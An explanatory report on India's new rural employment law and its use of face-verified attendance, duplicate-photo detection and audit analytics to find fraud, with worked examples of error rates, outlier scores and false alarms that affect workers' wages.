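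Maps are less helpful for spotting useless works. A map can show that a hamlet has no market shed, but not whether any traders would come to one, which the villagers know.

### The village assembly and the right to work

Critics of the new law argue that central templates and fixed allocations weaken the gram sabha (village assembly) and the right to work on demand. Parts of the Act count against the claim about the gram sabha. Schedule I requires "a strict bottom-up process" that starts with the village plan and needs the gram sabha's approval, which should make it harder for a politician to insert a favourite road. But block and district councils can also propose works, and the Programme Officer need only assign half of the works, by cost, to village councils.

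The gram sabha's approval also has a weak legal basis. The main part of the Act requires the council only to consider the gram sabha's recommendations. Only Schedule I requires its approval, so the central government could remove that requirement without a new Act, though there is no sign that it plans to.

By the time the assembly meets, the central and state governments have also made many of the decisions. The central government sets the list of works and the water percentages, and the state works out each village's allocation using a method set by the central government. The ministry's committee had instead recommended full autonomy for village councils in setting their priorities, without direction from the district, state or central government. It also wanted planning software to avoid restrictive dropdown menus and to include an "any other" option. The critics' point is hard to dismiss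 as mere politics because this committee was official and mostly made up of officials, although committees often recommend more autonomy than governments grant.

States can also give village councils a reason to plan whatever scores well. In July, Madhya Pradesh's rural development minister said that councils would be graded on performance and that their future funding would depend on their achievements and on paperwork showing how they had spent earlier money, according to The Hitavada's *Viksit Bharat G-Ram Ji ensure better planning, effective implementation* (2026).

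The critics have a stronger case on the right to work. The right remains, but a fixed allocation can pay for only a limited number of days. If the village with Rs 50 lakh spends 60 per cent of it on wages at Rs 300 a day, it can pay for 10,000 days of work. That is enough for about 230 households at last year's average of 43 days each, or 80 households at the full 125 days.

Under the new law, once a state has used up its allocation, each extra day of work costs it Rs 300 in wages, plus materials. The minimum unemployment allowance is Rs 75 a day for the first thirty days, a quarter of the wage, and Rs 150 a day after that, half the wage. The state therefore saves money by leaving people idle, even if it pays the full allowance it owes. Under MGNREGA, starting work on a pond was cheaper for the state than leaving people idle, because the central government paid the wages.

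## How attendance photographs and faces are checked

The scheme uses AI more for attendance than for planning. The attendance app compares workers' faces with stored photographs, and other software looks for photographs uploaded more than once. Workers wait for their wages while officials check the photographs that the software flags, so a mistake can quickly cost a worker money.

### From the worksite to the wage

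The rural development ministry launched the app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), in 2021 for MGNREGA and kept it for VB-G RAM G. A worksite supervisor called a mate usually operates it, photographing the workers at the start and end of the day. The phone adds the time and map coordinates to each photograph and uploads it, or stores it until there is a signal. Officials check the photographs against the muster roll. The attendance then goes into the wage list along with the engineer's measurements, and a Fund Transfer Order follows.

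The Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament in *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025) that since January 2023 it has required two photographs a day on all works except those that benefit a single household. At first, only about 80,200 of nearly 400,000 registered mates were using the NMMS app, according to IndiaSpend's *Flawed MGNREGS Attendance App Impacts Workers’ Pay*. By 25 July 2025, the app recorded 95.59 per cent of attendance.

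The ministry also told Parliament that it knew of no worker who had lost work or wages because of the app. It had received 95 complaints about the app through the central government's grievance portal, 47 of them from Bihar. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how often the app fails. Chakradhar Buddha, a researcher at the advocacy group LibTech India, points out in The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* that the photographs stay on the public website for only 15 days and that most workers have limited access to a smartphone. A worker whose photograph never arrived may not find out until her pay is short.

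The early photographs showed only that some people were at the site. The ministry later added a head count and a check for blinking eyes, and in March 2026 it introduced face authentication, which tests whether the person in front of the camera is the one named on the muster roll. The trusted photograph needed for comparison comes from e-KYC, in which a village functionary photographs the worker through NMMS and the system matches the picture with her Aadhaar record. Officials said this takes less than a minute per worker, according to The Statesman's *Centre pushes e-KYC to boost transparency in MGNREGA*.

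Many workers had not completed e-KYC when face checks began. Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Buddha write in The Wire's *NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA* that about 14.7 crore of 27.3 crore registered workers, or 54 per cent, had completed it. Some of the rest hadn't worked for years, so the share without e-KYC was probably smaller among people who wanted work.

### The seven tricks in the 2025 circular

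On 8 July 2025 the ministry sent the states a circular about misuse of the app. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* described the seven irregularities it listed:

- photographs that had nothing to do with the work
- old photographs in place of live ones, for example a picture of a picture
- a different number of people in the photograph and on the record
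- men and women in the photograph who didn't match the recorded sexes
- the same photograph on several muster rolls
- different workers in the morning and afternoon photographs
- no afternoon photograph at all

Some of these had been easy to spot by eye. BOOM's *Digital Divide and Corruption* reported that a workers' union in Rajasthan found identical pictures of a green bush on more than five muster rolls. Somebody had taken them minutes apart on 17 June and uploaded them almost together about four hours later. The time stamps and the upload system had worked, but the app did not check whether the picture contained a person.

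Other irregularities can have innocent causes. A phone battery may die before the afternoon photograph, or a worker may go home ill at noon. The ministry described another trick that is harder to explain innocently. The app blocked attendance for a new day if the previous afternoon's photograph was missing, and users got around this by deleting and reinstalling the app.

Three weeks after the circular, the ministry told Parliament that nobody had reported discrepancies between attendance in the app and on paper muster rolls. The circular and this statement can both be true, since an invented worker can appear in both records. If the same supervisor fills in both, their agreement is poor evidence that the worker was there.

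The ministry's remedy was to have people look at the photographs. Village councils had to check all of them every day, blocks 20 per cent, districts 10 per cent and states 5 per cent, as Buddha reported in The Wire. The percentage falls at each level, but each office covers so many more photographs that it has more to check than an office at the level below. The table shows the workload for an imaginary state with 30 districts, 10 blocks in each district and 50 village councils in each block. It assumes 20 photographs a day per council and 30 seconds to check each one.

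| Level | Photographs a day | Share to check | Photographs to check | Daily working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One village council | 20 | 100% | 20 | 10 minutes |
| One block | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One district | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| The state | 300,000 | 5% | 15,000 | 125 hours |

On these assumptions, the state office would need about 16 people working only on these checks, but the ministry told the states to use existing staff. The village council has the lightest load, and its check is the only complete one. It is also the least independent, because the council's own functionaries may have arranged the false attendance.

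The circular also tied pay to the photographs. A worker could get her full wage with two photographs, but got half with one and nothing with none. Buddha objects that the job scheme pays for measured work, so a woman who digs her full share should not lose Rs 150 of a Rs 300 wage because the afternoon upload failed. The objection is fair, but the photographs are still useful for showing who was there, which measuring the work can't do.

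### Reused photographs in Andhra Pradesh and Jaisalmer

By mid-2026 the central government was also using computers to search the photographs. Its technical analysis of attendance in Andhra Pradesh between 29 May and 10 June, in MGNREGA's last weeks, found the same pictures on different dates or different muster rolls. Andhrajyothy's *‘ఉపాధి’ హాజరు యాప్‌ దుర్వినియోగం* (2026), a report in Telugu, counted 1,728 suspect muster rolls, including 863 from Visakhapatnam and one from Guntur.

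The state's rural development commissioner told district officials to investigate the list and find out whether the labourers had really worked, why the photographs were repeated, and whether a technical fault was to blame. He also told them to examine the phones, user accounts, times and coordinates, and to act against staff only if they proved wrongdoing. A cluster like Visakhapatnam's could come from local fraud or from a fault affecting many phones in one area.

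A much larger case emerged in August in Jaisalmer, a district of Rajasthan. On 21 August the ministry and the state government discussed about 2.56 lakh (256,000) cases of duplicate photographs in workers' face authentication across the state. Jaisalmer accounted for 2.05 lakh of them, or 80 per cent, according to *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI carried by webindia123. Jaisalmer's cases came from one block, Sam, where the village of Pochhina had 59,715.

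Hemant Swaroop Mathur, a senior state official for the scheme, said he was visiting to investigate flaws that a government audit had found in the app. Five teams went to several villages and found neither workers nor completed work in most of the areas they inspected. Mathur said investigators suspected that somebody had built a cloned app that skips the official one's checks. People also reportedly marked attendance from outside the 50-metre zone around the worksite, and some entries had no photograph.

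ANI did not give the period that the 2.05 lakh cases cover. If they all date from the new scheme, they built up in at most 52 days, or about 1,150 a day in Pochhina. That is a lot for one village, and part of the explanation may be that the software counts every matching pair of photographs. If a supervisor uses one photograph 100 times, there are 99 repeat uploads but 4,950 matching pairs. The number of false workers or days therefore cannot be worked out from the number of "cases".

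The amount of money involved is also uncertain. Officials spoke of suspected irregularities worth "crores of rupees". If every case represented one false day's work at Rs 300, the total would be Rs 6.15 crore. But Mathur said officials had rejected a significant number of the entries, so the scheme may have paid out much less. He promised details once the inspections were complete, but no final finding or recovered sum has come to light since.

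Even so, the Jaisalmer case is the best evidence so far that searching for duplicate photographs can uncover real fraud. Inspectors used the software's count to choose which villages to visit, and found work missing there. The case also showed the limits of face authentication, which had been running for months and had not stopped the entries.

### How software finds a reused photograph

The ministry has not made its method public. A standard way to find reused images is to give each one a compact fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or brightens the picture. One common version works like this:

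1. The software turns the photograph grey and shrinks it to a grid nine squares wide and eight high.
2. In each row, it compares every square with the one on its right. It writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't.
3. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a code of 64 ones and zeros.
4. The software counts the positions at which two codes differ. If there are five or fewer, say, it flags the photographs as a likely match.

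If four neighbouring squares have brightness values of 200, 180, 190 and 90, the comparisons give 1, 0, 1. Brightening the picture so that each value rises by 10 doesn't change these results. Two unrelated photographs would differ at about half of the 64 positions.

The method can miss reused photographs and flag genuine ones. Cropping or mirroring an old photograph can change its code enough to hide the match. Two genuine portraits of the same woman against the same wall on successive mornings may look nearly identical once the software has shrunk them to 72 squares. An app that uploads the same picture twice after losing its connection would also create a duplicate without any fraud.

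A million photographs taken in a single day form about 500 billion pairs. Even if the software wrongly matched only one in ten billion unrelated pairs, it would produce about 50 false matches. A well-designed system would therefore use the fingerprint to shortlist pairs, then compare the full images, times and phones.

Checking for duplicates catches reused photographs, which face matching is bound to miss. If a supervisor uploads last Tuesday's photograph of a worker, the worker's face will still match her stored picture.

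### The version launched in October 2026

Chouhan, the rural development minister, launched a new version of NMMS on 23 October 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras and other technical agencies helped develop it, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026), a Hindi report from the news agency PTI, listed its features as AI face verification, liveness detection, security checks on the phone, protection against cloning and tampering, and offline attendance.

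Liveness detection tests whether the camera is looking at a living person. Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026) reported that supervisors had been getting past the March version by photographing photographs of workers. A simple test requires the person to blink, which a printed picture can't show. But a video can show a face blinking, and Kuruva and Buddha wrote before the upgrade that NMMS appeared to accept such videos. Stronger tests check for signs of a screen, such as glare or a flat surface, or require a randomly chosen movement so that a matching video can't be prepared in advance.

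The phone checks guard against cloned apps, which could send the server a stored photograph with false coordinates and report that the face had matched. To prevent this, the server can require proof from the phone's operating system that the app is genuine and unaltered. It is not publicly known whether NMMS uses this method. Offline attendance is harder to protect because the server receives nothing until the phone reconnects, and by then somebody may have altered the stored record.

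Chouhan said recording attendance in the app does not automatically trigger payment. AI software flags suspicious or repeated photographs, and wage lists and fund transfer orders are held until somebody verifies the entries. Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi newspaper, adds that the electronic measurement book, the digital record of how much people dug, is part of the check before payment.

This is a clearer use of AI to look for fraud than anything in the July announcement, and it affects wages directly. The July assurance that people make the decisions covered only projects. For attendance, Andhrajyothy reported that a suspect entry automatically stops the fund transfer for the work concerned until officials correct the fault. If the stop applies to the whole work, one reused photograph could delay everybody's pay. A gang of 20 that had worked six days at Rs 300 a day would be waiting for Rs 36,000,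 even if 19 of them had nothing to do with the photograph.

Reports of cloned apps continued after the launch. On 4 November Jairam Ramesh, a former rural development minister from the opposition Congress party, cited a new case in Sant Kabir Nagar district in Uttar Pradesh and an earlier one in Gorakhpur in an attack on the government, according to The Avenue Mail's *Congress slams BJP over MGNREGA attendance scam* (2026). The report gives no date for the false entries, which may have gone through the old version, so the case is not evidence that the new protections have failed.

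### How a face match works

Face verification compares two pictures, one from e-KYC and one from the worksite. The software finds the face in each and lines up the eyes and mouth. A neural network, trained on many pictures of the same people in different conditions, then turns each face into a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Two pictures of one person should give similar lists. The software calculates a similarity score and accepts the match if the score reaches a set threshold.

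Suppose face-match scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.60. A worker named Sita scores 0.72 on a cloudy morning and the app accepts her. The next day, in harsh sunlight, she scores 0.55 and the app refuses her. Her sister, trying to sign in as Sita, scores 0.58 and is also refused. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would let Sita in on both days, but also her sister. No threshold can accept Sita's 0.55 and refuse her sister's 0.58, though a better camera or a more recent stored picture might separate their scores.

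The ministry has published neither its threshold nor its error rates. If, for example, genuine workers made one million attendances a day and the false rejection rate were 1 per cent, the app would refuse 10,000 genuine workers a day or send them for manual checking. At Rs 300 each, Rs 30 lakh in daily wages would depend on how these cases were handled.

It also matters whether the same 10,000 people fail each day. If failures were random, a worker who did all 125 days would have about a 71 per cent chance of being refused at least once, but most workers would lose only a day or two. In practice, the same people are likely to fail repeatedly, because their stored photograph is old or their face has changed. If all the failures fell on the same 1 per cent of workers, those workers could never sign in, but the average error rate would be the same.

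### What happens when a match fails

Accounts from worksites suggest that the error rate can be far above 1 per cent in some places. Kuruva and Buddha reported in The Wire that about 30 workers in Karnataka's Raichur district waited five hours to have their attendance recorded. Over nearly 45 minutes of attempts, the app accepted one of them. Another worker, with more than ten years in the programme and a completed e-KYC, lost three days of work because his face didn't match his stored picture. In Telangana, the app repeatedly failed to record a man's attendance, then accepted him after he put talcum powder on his face.

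In the field accounts cited for Andhra Pradesh, 30 to 40 per cent of workers could not get their attendance properly registered. This is not a measured false rejection rate. It may include network faults and mistakes in linking workers to muster rolls, and researchers looking for problems are more likely to visit sites that have them. The accounts all predate the October version, which may work better. Still, when 30 people fail together at one site, the cause is more likely to be the phone, the network or the server than unusual faces. A laboratory test of the matching software would not detect those faults.

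Failed matches can also create new opportunities for corruption. In one village, about 150 workers lost their attendance because of faults in the system, and local officials asked them for a lump sum to restore it. Genuine workers need a manual override, but whoever controls it can demand money to use it.

The Act requires some form of biometric attendance every day. It is less clear how soon every site must switch to the new version of the app, because reports of the launch give no national deadline. Four days after the launch, Nai Dunia reported that Chhattisgarh would adopt the new version soon, so it was not yet in use everywhere.

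Chouhan said that elderly and disabled workers, and sites with technical problems, would be exempt from AI-based attendance. Under the rules that the ministry described in 2025, block officials could grant an exemption when attendance could not be uploaded. The ministry has not said whether the same officials will decide on failed face matches, how many attempts a worker gets, or whether she may start work while she waits. If she can't start until the app matches her face, she may lose pay for the digging she missed, even if her attendance is corrected that evening.

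### What the smartcard trial can and can't tell us

There is no known randomised trial of face-checked attendance in the jobs scheme. The closest good evidence comes from an earlier experiment with payments under MGNREGA. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied biometric smartcards in eight districts of Andhra Pradesh with a combined population of about 19 million.

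With the state government's agreement, the economists randomly chose 112 of 157 subdistricts to get the cards first and compared them with the 45 that got them later. Workers in the early group could collect wages in their village from a bank's agent, who checked their fingerprints on a portable device. The economists surveyed households and compared what people said they had received with what the government had recorded paying them.

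After two years, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts used the new system. Even so, workers there spent 22 minutes less collecting a payment, a saving of a fifth, and received their money roughly six to ten days sooner. The share of spending that didn't reach workers was 12.7 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, where it was about 31 per cent. Official spending didn't change, so the workers' gain came from money that others had been taking. The economists found no sign that the cards had reduced access to the programme.

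These results support checking identity, but a payment card differs from an attendance check. The card tested whether the right person was collecting the money, not whether she had done any work. The bank's agent was also outside the worksite's chain of command, whereas NMMS runs on a phone held by the supervisor, who may be the one adding false names. Wages now go straight into workers' accounts, so some of the theft that the cards prevented may already have become harder.

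A failed check also did less harm in the trial. The state still allowed payments without biometric confirmation, so a worker with worn fingerprints could get her money another way. If the attendance app rejects a worker in the morning, she may lose the chance to earn that day's wage.

The same three economists found worse results when the check was compulsory. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reports their randomised trial in Jharkhand of a rule that people confirm their identity biometrically to collect subsidised food. By itself, the requirement did not reduce theft. Households that had not previously linked an identity number to their ration entitlement lost about 10 per cent of their benefits. The trial involved food rations and fingerprints rather than wages and faces, but a compulsory check with uneven enrolment is closer to NMMS than the smartcards were.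 Given the losses in Jharkhand, the exemptions matter at least as much as the accuracy of the face-matching software.

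## How suspicious works and payments are flagged

An invented worker leaves traces in the muster roll, bank records and work measurements as well as the attendance app. Software can compare these records with one another, with those of similar villages and with pictures of the site. India's national auditor has screened the job scheme's data in this way and found works that existed only on paper. There is much less evidence that the rural development ministry routinely runs such checks before it pays.

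### The records available for screening

The Act already lists most of the records useful to screening software, because a village council has to give them to the gram sabha for its social audit. They include muster rolls, bills, measurement books, sanction orders and geotagged photographs, according to India Code's text. The software could also use bank transfers and satellite or drone images.

| Record | What it shows | What software could compare it with |
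|---|---|---|
| Muster rolls | Who worked, where and on which days | Other muster rolls for the same dates |
| Bills | Supplier, bill number, date and amount | Bills paid by other councils, and tax records |
| Measurements | How much the workers dug or built | Days of attendance, or a drone survey |
| Bank transfers | Which account received how much | Accounts of other workers, officials and suppliers |
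| Work coordinates and photographs | Where the work is and how it looked | Nearby works, and earlier photographs |
| Satellite or drone images | Whether the ground changed | Older images of the same spot |

Village and block staff produce most of these records. The national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reported that under MGNREGA in Jharkhand, the village secretary maintained the muster roll and an assistant to the Programme Officer uploaded it with the pay orders. Two officials working together can make these entries match, but they have far less control over bank records or satellite images.

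Many records are also incomplete. In CAG's sample of 400 job cards in Rajasthan, 65.5 per cent had incomplete work entries and 62.75 per cent had no payment details, Mathrubhumi reported. A program that treated every blank as suspicious would flag most of that sample. Other faults don't appear in the database. In Karnataka, officials printed muster rolls without using the scheme's software, according to MyInd's *CAG audit exposes fraud, delays, policy violations in Karnataka’s MGNREGA scheme*. Another CAG state audit found muster rolls with missing signatures and overwriting, and a typed copy of a roll doesn't show the overwriting.

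### Which checks are running

The July announcement in Hindustan Times did not name a particular check. Other documents are more specific, though several of them concern other schemes.

| Check | Who is responsible | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Search for reused attendance photographs | Rural development ministry | Running on the job scheme |
| Seven fixed rules for works, bills and job cards | CAG | Used in a 2026 audit of MGNREGA in Himachal Pradesh |
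| Outlier tests on payments | CAG's state offices | Required by CAG's audit procedure; no known result for the job scheme |
| Map of places that auditors haven't covered | Ministry's internal audit portal | Available |
| Predictive analytics and automated risk assessment | Ministry's internal audit portal | Planned |
| Comparison of photographs of neighbouring houses | Rural development ministry | In use in the rural housing scheme |
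| Search for bank accounts that move stolen money | Central bank's innovation hub | Running, but not built for the job scheme |
| Satellite and drone checks of works | Central and state authorities | Announced |

The entries for the audit portal come from Informatics. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) said that monitoring of the job scheme will use satellite imagery and digital mapping. In May 2026, the head of CAG said it is also using AI to analyse whole datasets, but he described near real-time detection of supplier cartels as something for the future, News Arena India reported.

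A check meant to stop a payment has to be quick. The Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament in *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025) that the attendance app lets officials generate wage lists and Fund Transfer Orders on the same day as the attendance. CAG's audits usually come months or years later, when the money has already been paid and has to be recovered.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags any record that breaks a condition set in advance. Suppose a worker appears on the muster rolls for a pond and for a road eight kilometres away on the same day. A program can find this by sorting all attendance records by job card number, name and date, then listing anyone with two work codes on one day. This method is standard, but no public document shows that the ministry uses it on the new scheme.

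A computer could just as easily test other conditions in the Act. Nobody may work more than six days in a week, and a new work normally needs at least ten available labourers. The ten-labourer minimum has exceptions for hilly areas and tree planting, so a program that ignored them would wrongly flag many permitted works, for example in the Himalayas.

Auditors tested seven rules on MGNREGA data in Himachal Pradesh, according to CAG's *Inspection Report on Data-led Hybrid Audit on the execution of works*. They looked for:

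- works with large bills for materials and almost no labour
- one supplier using the same bill number in several villages
- one bill number repeated within a single work, for bills above Rs 1 lakh
- a supplier with at least 90 per cent of a village's purchases, or more than Rs 1 crore
- two works with the same name but different codes
- workers aged 90 or over
- several job cards with the same name for the head of the household

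The first rule has produced the most informative results. The auditors started with about 27,200 unfinished works, picked 151 that had generated no more than 33 days of labour each, and inspected the sites with local officials. At 112 sites, the council had bought materials but nobody had built anything. The materials cost Rs 1.57 crore and the wages less than Rs 1 lakh. In one village in Mandi district, the records listed Rs 8.24 lakh of materials for a tiled road and one day of labour.

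The village councils blamed heavy rain, land disputes and workers who didn't want the jobs. CAG rejected these explanations because the works still hadn't begun after two to seven years, and because a council should settle a land dispute before buying cement. Its general finding was only that misappropriation could not be ruled out, so it did not prove theft at all 112 sites.

The bill-number rule flagged 39 numbers that four suppliers had used on 79 bills, worth Rs 15.35 lakh in all. A supplier may have billed several villages for one delivery. Alternatively, he may have kept a separate bill book for each village, which would break the tax rules but would not mean that any cement was missing. CAG had not checked the suppliers' tax returns. The block official in Dharampur replied in May 2026 that he would verify the original records.

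Rules can also compare two databases. In Karnataka, CAG found 462 cases in which the job scheme paid wages for construction stages of houses already marked complete in the housing scheme's records, according to Organiser's *CAG flags large-scale irregularities in rural housing works* (2026). Organiser is a Hindu nationalist weekly, but the figures are CAG's. An official who marked a house complete too early would create the same mismatch.

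Some rules are bound to flag honest people. Two unrelated villagers can easily both be called Ram Singh, so the rule on household heads needs a second detail, such as a photograph or a father's name. The Himachal auditors took these cases from an "alert report" in the scheme's own software, which can evidently list some of them. But in Maharashtra the software had no check to stop officials from registering such cards, according to Governance Now's *Audit flags gaps in MGNREGS implementation in Maharashtra despite high fund utilisation*.

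A rule misses any fraud its author didn't think of, and a fraudster who knows the limit can stay just inside it. He can enter an invented worker's age as 89, or split a Rs 1.8 lakh bill into two Rs 90,000 bills with different numbers. Organiser's *Massive misappropriation under MGNREGA exposed in Karnataka* (2026) reported a similar case from the Karnataka audit, in which somebody in Koppal district split a check dam into two smaller works to avoid the tendering rules. The low-labour rule would also be cheap to evade. At Rs 300 a day, 40 days of false attendance cost Rs 12,000 in wages, which is very little compared with Rs 8 lakh of materials, and the fraudster may get most of it back from the people whose names he used.

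### Outlier scores

An outlier test needs no fixed limit on labour or spending. It measures how far a record lies from similar ones. The simplest version is the z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the village's figure, m is the comparison group's average, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's figures spread around that average. Suppose 20 villages with similar populations and rainfall averaged 2,000 days of labour in August, with a standard deviation of 400. A village that recorded 3,400 days has a score of (3,400 − 2,000) / 400 = 3.5. Software that flags scores above 3 would flag this village.

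CAG's *Standard Operating Procedure on Data-Driven Compliance Audit* tells auditors to apply fixed rules to every transaction and then look for outliers using 10 to 15 features, such as the timing of a payment or repeated beneficiaries. For public works in states without a works accounting system, it recommends calculating z-scores over three years of payments. CAG applies this procedure after payments are made, and the procedure is not evidence that the ministry scores muster rolls before payment.

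The choice of feature strongly affects which works are flagged. The 112 unbuilt works in Himachal Pradesh had cost an average of Rs 1.4 lakh each in materials, which would hardly stand out in a state where completed works cost about Rs 1 lakh on average. But materials made up 99 per cent of the spending on them, compared with about 40 per cent of statewide spending on materials and unskilled wages over three years. A score based on total cost could easily have missed these works, while one based on the share spent on materials would have ranked them near the top.

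High scores often have legitimate causes. The village with 3,400 days may have had a failed harvest or taken back migrants who lost their jobs in the city, and a job guarantee ought to provide more work at such times.

Widespread fraud is harder for an outlier test to find than isolated fraud. If all 20 villages pad their muster rolls by a fifth, the average and the standard deviation both rise by a fifth and every score stays the same. In Jaisalmer, for example, six villages in one block accounted for about 88 per cent of the district's duplicate-photograph cases, according to webindia123's preliminary figures, so any one of them would have looked fairly ordinary compared with the other five.

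Small comparison groups cause a similar problem. In a group of ten that includes the suspect village, no village can score above 3, however many false workdays it reports, because its own figure raises both the average and the standard deviation. Leaving the suspect village out of the calculation fixes this. Using the median (the middle figure) instead of the average also works, because one extreme village barely changes it.

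A fraudster can also stay under the threshold. A village that needs 2,000 days could add 1,200 false ones, worth Rs 3.6 lakh in a month, and reach a score of exactly 3. Or he can increase the theft slowly. A junior assistant at a hospital in Angul, Odisha, first overpaid himself by a few thousand rupees and eventually drew up to Rs 14 lakh in a month, according to CAG's procedure. A check of each month against the previous few might well miss such gradual growth, but comparing his pay with that of other junior assistants would have exposed it years earlier.

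### Links between accounts, officials and suppliers

Some frauds are noticeable only when investigators look at the payments together, because each payment looks normal on its own. Link analysis treats people, phone numbers, bank accounts and companies as points and draws a line between any two that share a detail. The software then looks for unusual clusters.

Suppose 12 workers in three villages each earn Rs 1,800, an ordinary amount, but all 12 bank accounts are linked to the same phone number. The number belongs to a cement supplier whose registered address is the home of a council head. A search for phone numbers linked to more than, say, five accounts would find this cluster, which an attendance check would miss, but it wouldn't show whether the workers had done any work.

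CAG's auditors used a simple form of this method in Angul. They noticed that a payment for office expenses had gone to the junior assistant's personal account, so they searched the treasury data for every other payment to it. They found that he was drawing a salary at the level of a far more senior official. His superior had apparently shared a password with him, which let him approve the bills he prepared. The database let the auditors trace the account back to 2017, but only after a person reading vouchers had spotted the first clue.

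To check suppliers, CAG's procedure suggests using the national company register, which covers directors and ownership, and tax records, which can help expose shell companies. Banks have a related tool, MuleHunt AI, which looks for "mule" accounts, through which criminals move stolen money. The Reserve Bank's innovation hub developed it, and it was in operation by September 2026, Mathrubhumi reported in Malayalam. It looks at transaction patterns, rapid transfers, devices and false identity documents. It targets online fraud, and there is no evidence that the job scheme uses it. The scheme would need different settings, because the account of a wage earner who withdraws all her money on payday could look a little like a mule account.

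Shared details are common in villages. A family may own one phone, and a remote council may buy all its cement from the only shop within 20 kilometres. CAG's 90 per cent rule would also flag those purchases. Link analysis misses relationships that leave no record, such as a cash payment or a friendship. Fraudsters can also avoid links by giving each account its own SIM card, or by registering three firms in different cousins' names and splitting the orders among them. This costs some money and involves more people, any of whom might reveal the fraud.

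### Before-and-after images

The Mandi road also shows how useful it can be to compare pictures of a site from before and after the planned work. The auditors had a geotagged photograph of the site from 30 December 2023, before work was due to start. When they visited on 8 January 2026, Rs 8.24 lakh had been spent but nobody had laid the road. The auditors didn't need AI to check one site, but software could make the same comparison for thousands.

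For a pond, a standard satellite method uses the fact that water reflects very little near-infrared light:

water index = (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared)

If the bare field reflects 10 per cent of green light and 30 per cent of near-infrared, its index is (0.10 − 0.30) / (0.10 + 0.30) = −0.5. If the same spot reflects 8 per cent of green and 3 per cent of near-infrared after the monsoon, the index rises to about +0.45, and the software would record new water. If the index stayed at −0.5, the software would flag the pond for a visit.

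Satellite checks work best for large, open works. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, so a pond 30 metres square covers only about nine pixels. Clouds hide many sites during the monsoon, and a pond that was properly dug may be dry by March. The images show a pond's area but not its depth, so a supervisor could dig one metre deep and claim two.

A drone can measure depth by taking overlapping photographs, which software uses to model the ground's height before and after the work. A pond of 900 square metres dug to an average of 1.5 metres has a volume of 1,350 cubic metres. If the measurement book records 1,800, the engineer would need to explain the gap of 450. An error of ten centimetres in the average height would change the result by only 90 cubic metres, so it couldn't account for the gap. Silt from one heavy monsoon might explain part of it, so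 it is better to fly the drone soon after the digging ends.

Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి పనులపై ఏఐ* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report, describes plans for officials to investigate when satellite or drone measurements disagree with the measurement book. Each district's ombudsperson, who handles complaints, would have access to a drone. The report also says that AI compares the morning and afternoon photographs and automatically rejects a muster roll if they show no progress. That would be drastic, because workers digging just outside the frame or carrying soil to a distant embankment could do a full day's work that the photographs didn't show. Most of the article is in the future tense, and no known official document confirms the automatic rejection.

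The ministry has more experience with photographs of houses. In its rural housing scheme, software calculates how similar a house under inspection is to others nearby, according to the Ministry of Rural Development's *Introduction of AwaasPlus App under PMAY-G* (2025). A high similarity score could reveal that one house was photographed for two grants. But neighbouring houses built to the same design will also score highly, and a house is easier to recognise than a stretch of dug earth.

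Satellite images can't show whether labourers did the digging or an excavator replaced them. Fraudsters who expect satellite checks can choose works that are hard to see from above, such as paths under trees or canal repairs. They may also prefer works for a single household, because these don't need the twice-daily attendance photographs.

### Why most flags can be wrong

All of these methods produce false alarms, and when fraud is uncommon, even a fairly accurate tool can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 muster rolls, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. If it catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent rolls and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 160 fraudulent rolls and 490 honest ones.

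1. There are 200 fraudulent rolls and 9,800 honest ones.
2. The tool flags 160 of the fraudulent rolls and misses 40.
3. It also flags 490 honest rolls, which is 5 per cent of 9,800.
4. It therefore raises 650 flags, of which 160 are right. That is 24.6 per cent, or about one in four.

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is:

share right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

In this formula, p is the share of rolls that are fraudulent, c is the share of fraudulent rolls that the tool catches, and f is the share of honest rolls that it wrongly flags. Most flagged rolls are honest because there are 49 honest rolls for every fraudulent one. If each of the 490 wrongly flagged rolls lists 20 workers who earned Rs 36,000 between them, the false alarms affect nearly 10,000 workers and Rs 1.76 crore in legitimate wages.

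Most tools score each roll and flag those above a threshold, which officials can adjust. The next table adds two other settings, with invented but plausible accuracy figures.

| Threshold | Fraudulent rolls caught | Honest rolls flagged | Total flags | Share right | Fraudulent rolls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 (95%) | 1,470 (15%) | 1,660 | 11% | 10 |
| Middle | 160 (80%) | 490 (5%) | 650 | 25% | 40 |
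| High | 100 (50%) | 98 (1%) | 198 | 51% | 100 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes 392 false alarms but lets 60 more fraudulent rolls through. The right threshold depends on what happens after a roll is flagged. The low threshold may be reasonable if an auditor only glances at the file, but if a flag stops wages, even the high threshold would delay pay for 98 honest work gangs.

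The Himachal audit shows the same trade-off with real works. Of the 110 works with no more than five days of labour, 95 (86 per cent) had materials but no construction, compared with 17 of the 41 works (41 per cent) with six to 33 days. A cut-off at five days would have given the auditors a higher hit rate, but they would have missed 17 unbuilt works with Rs 19 lakh of materials. All 151 works were already under suspicion, so we can't tell from the audit how many unbuilt works the rule missed.

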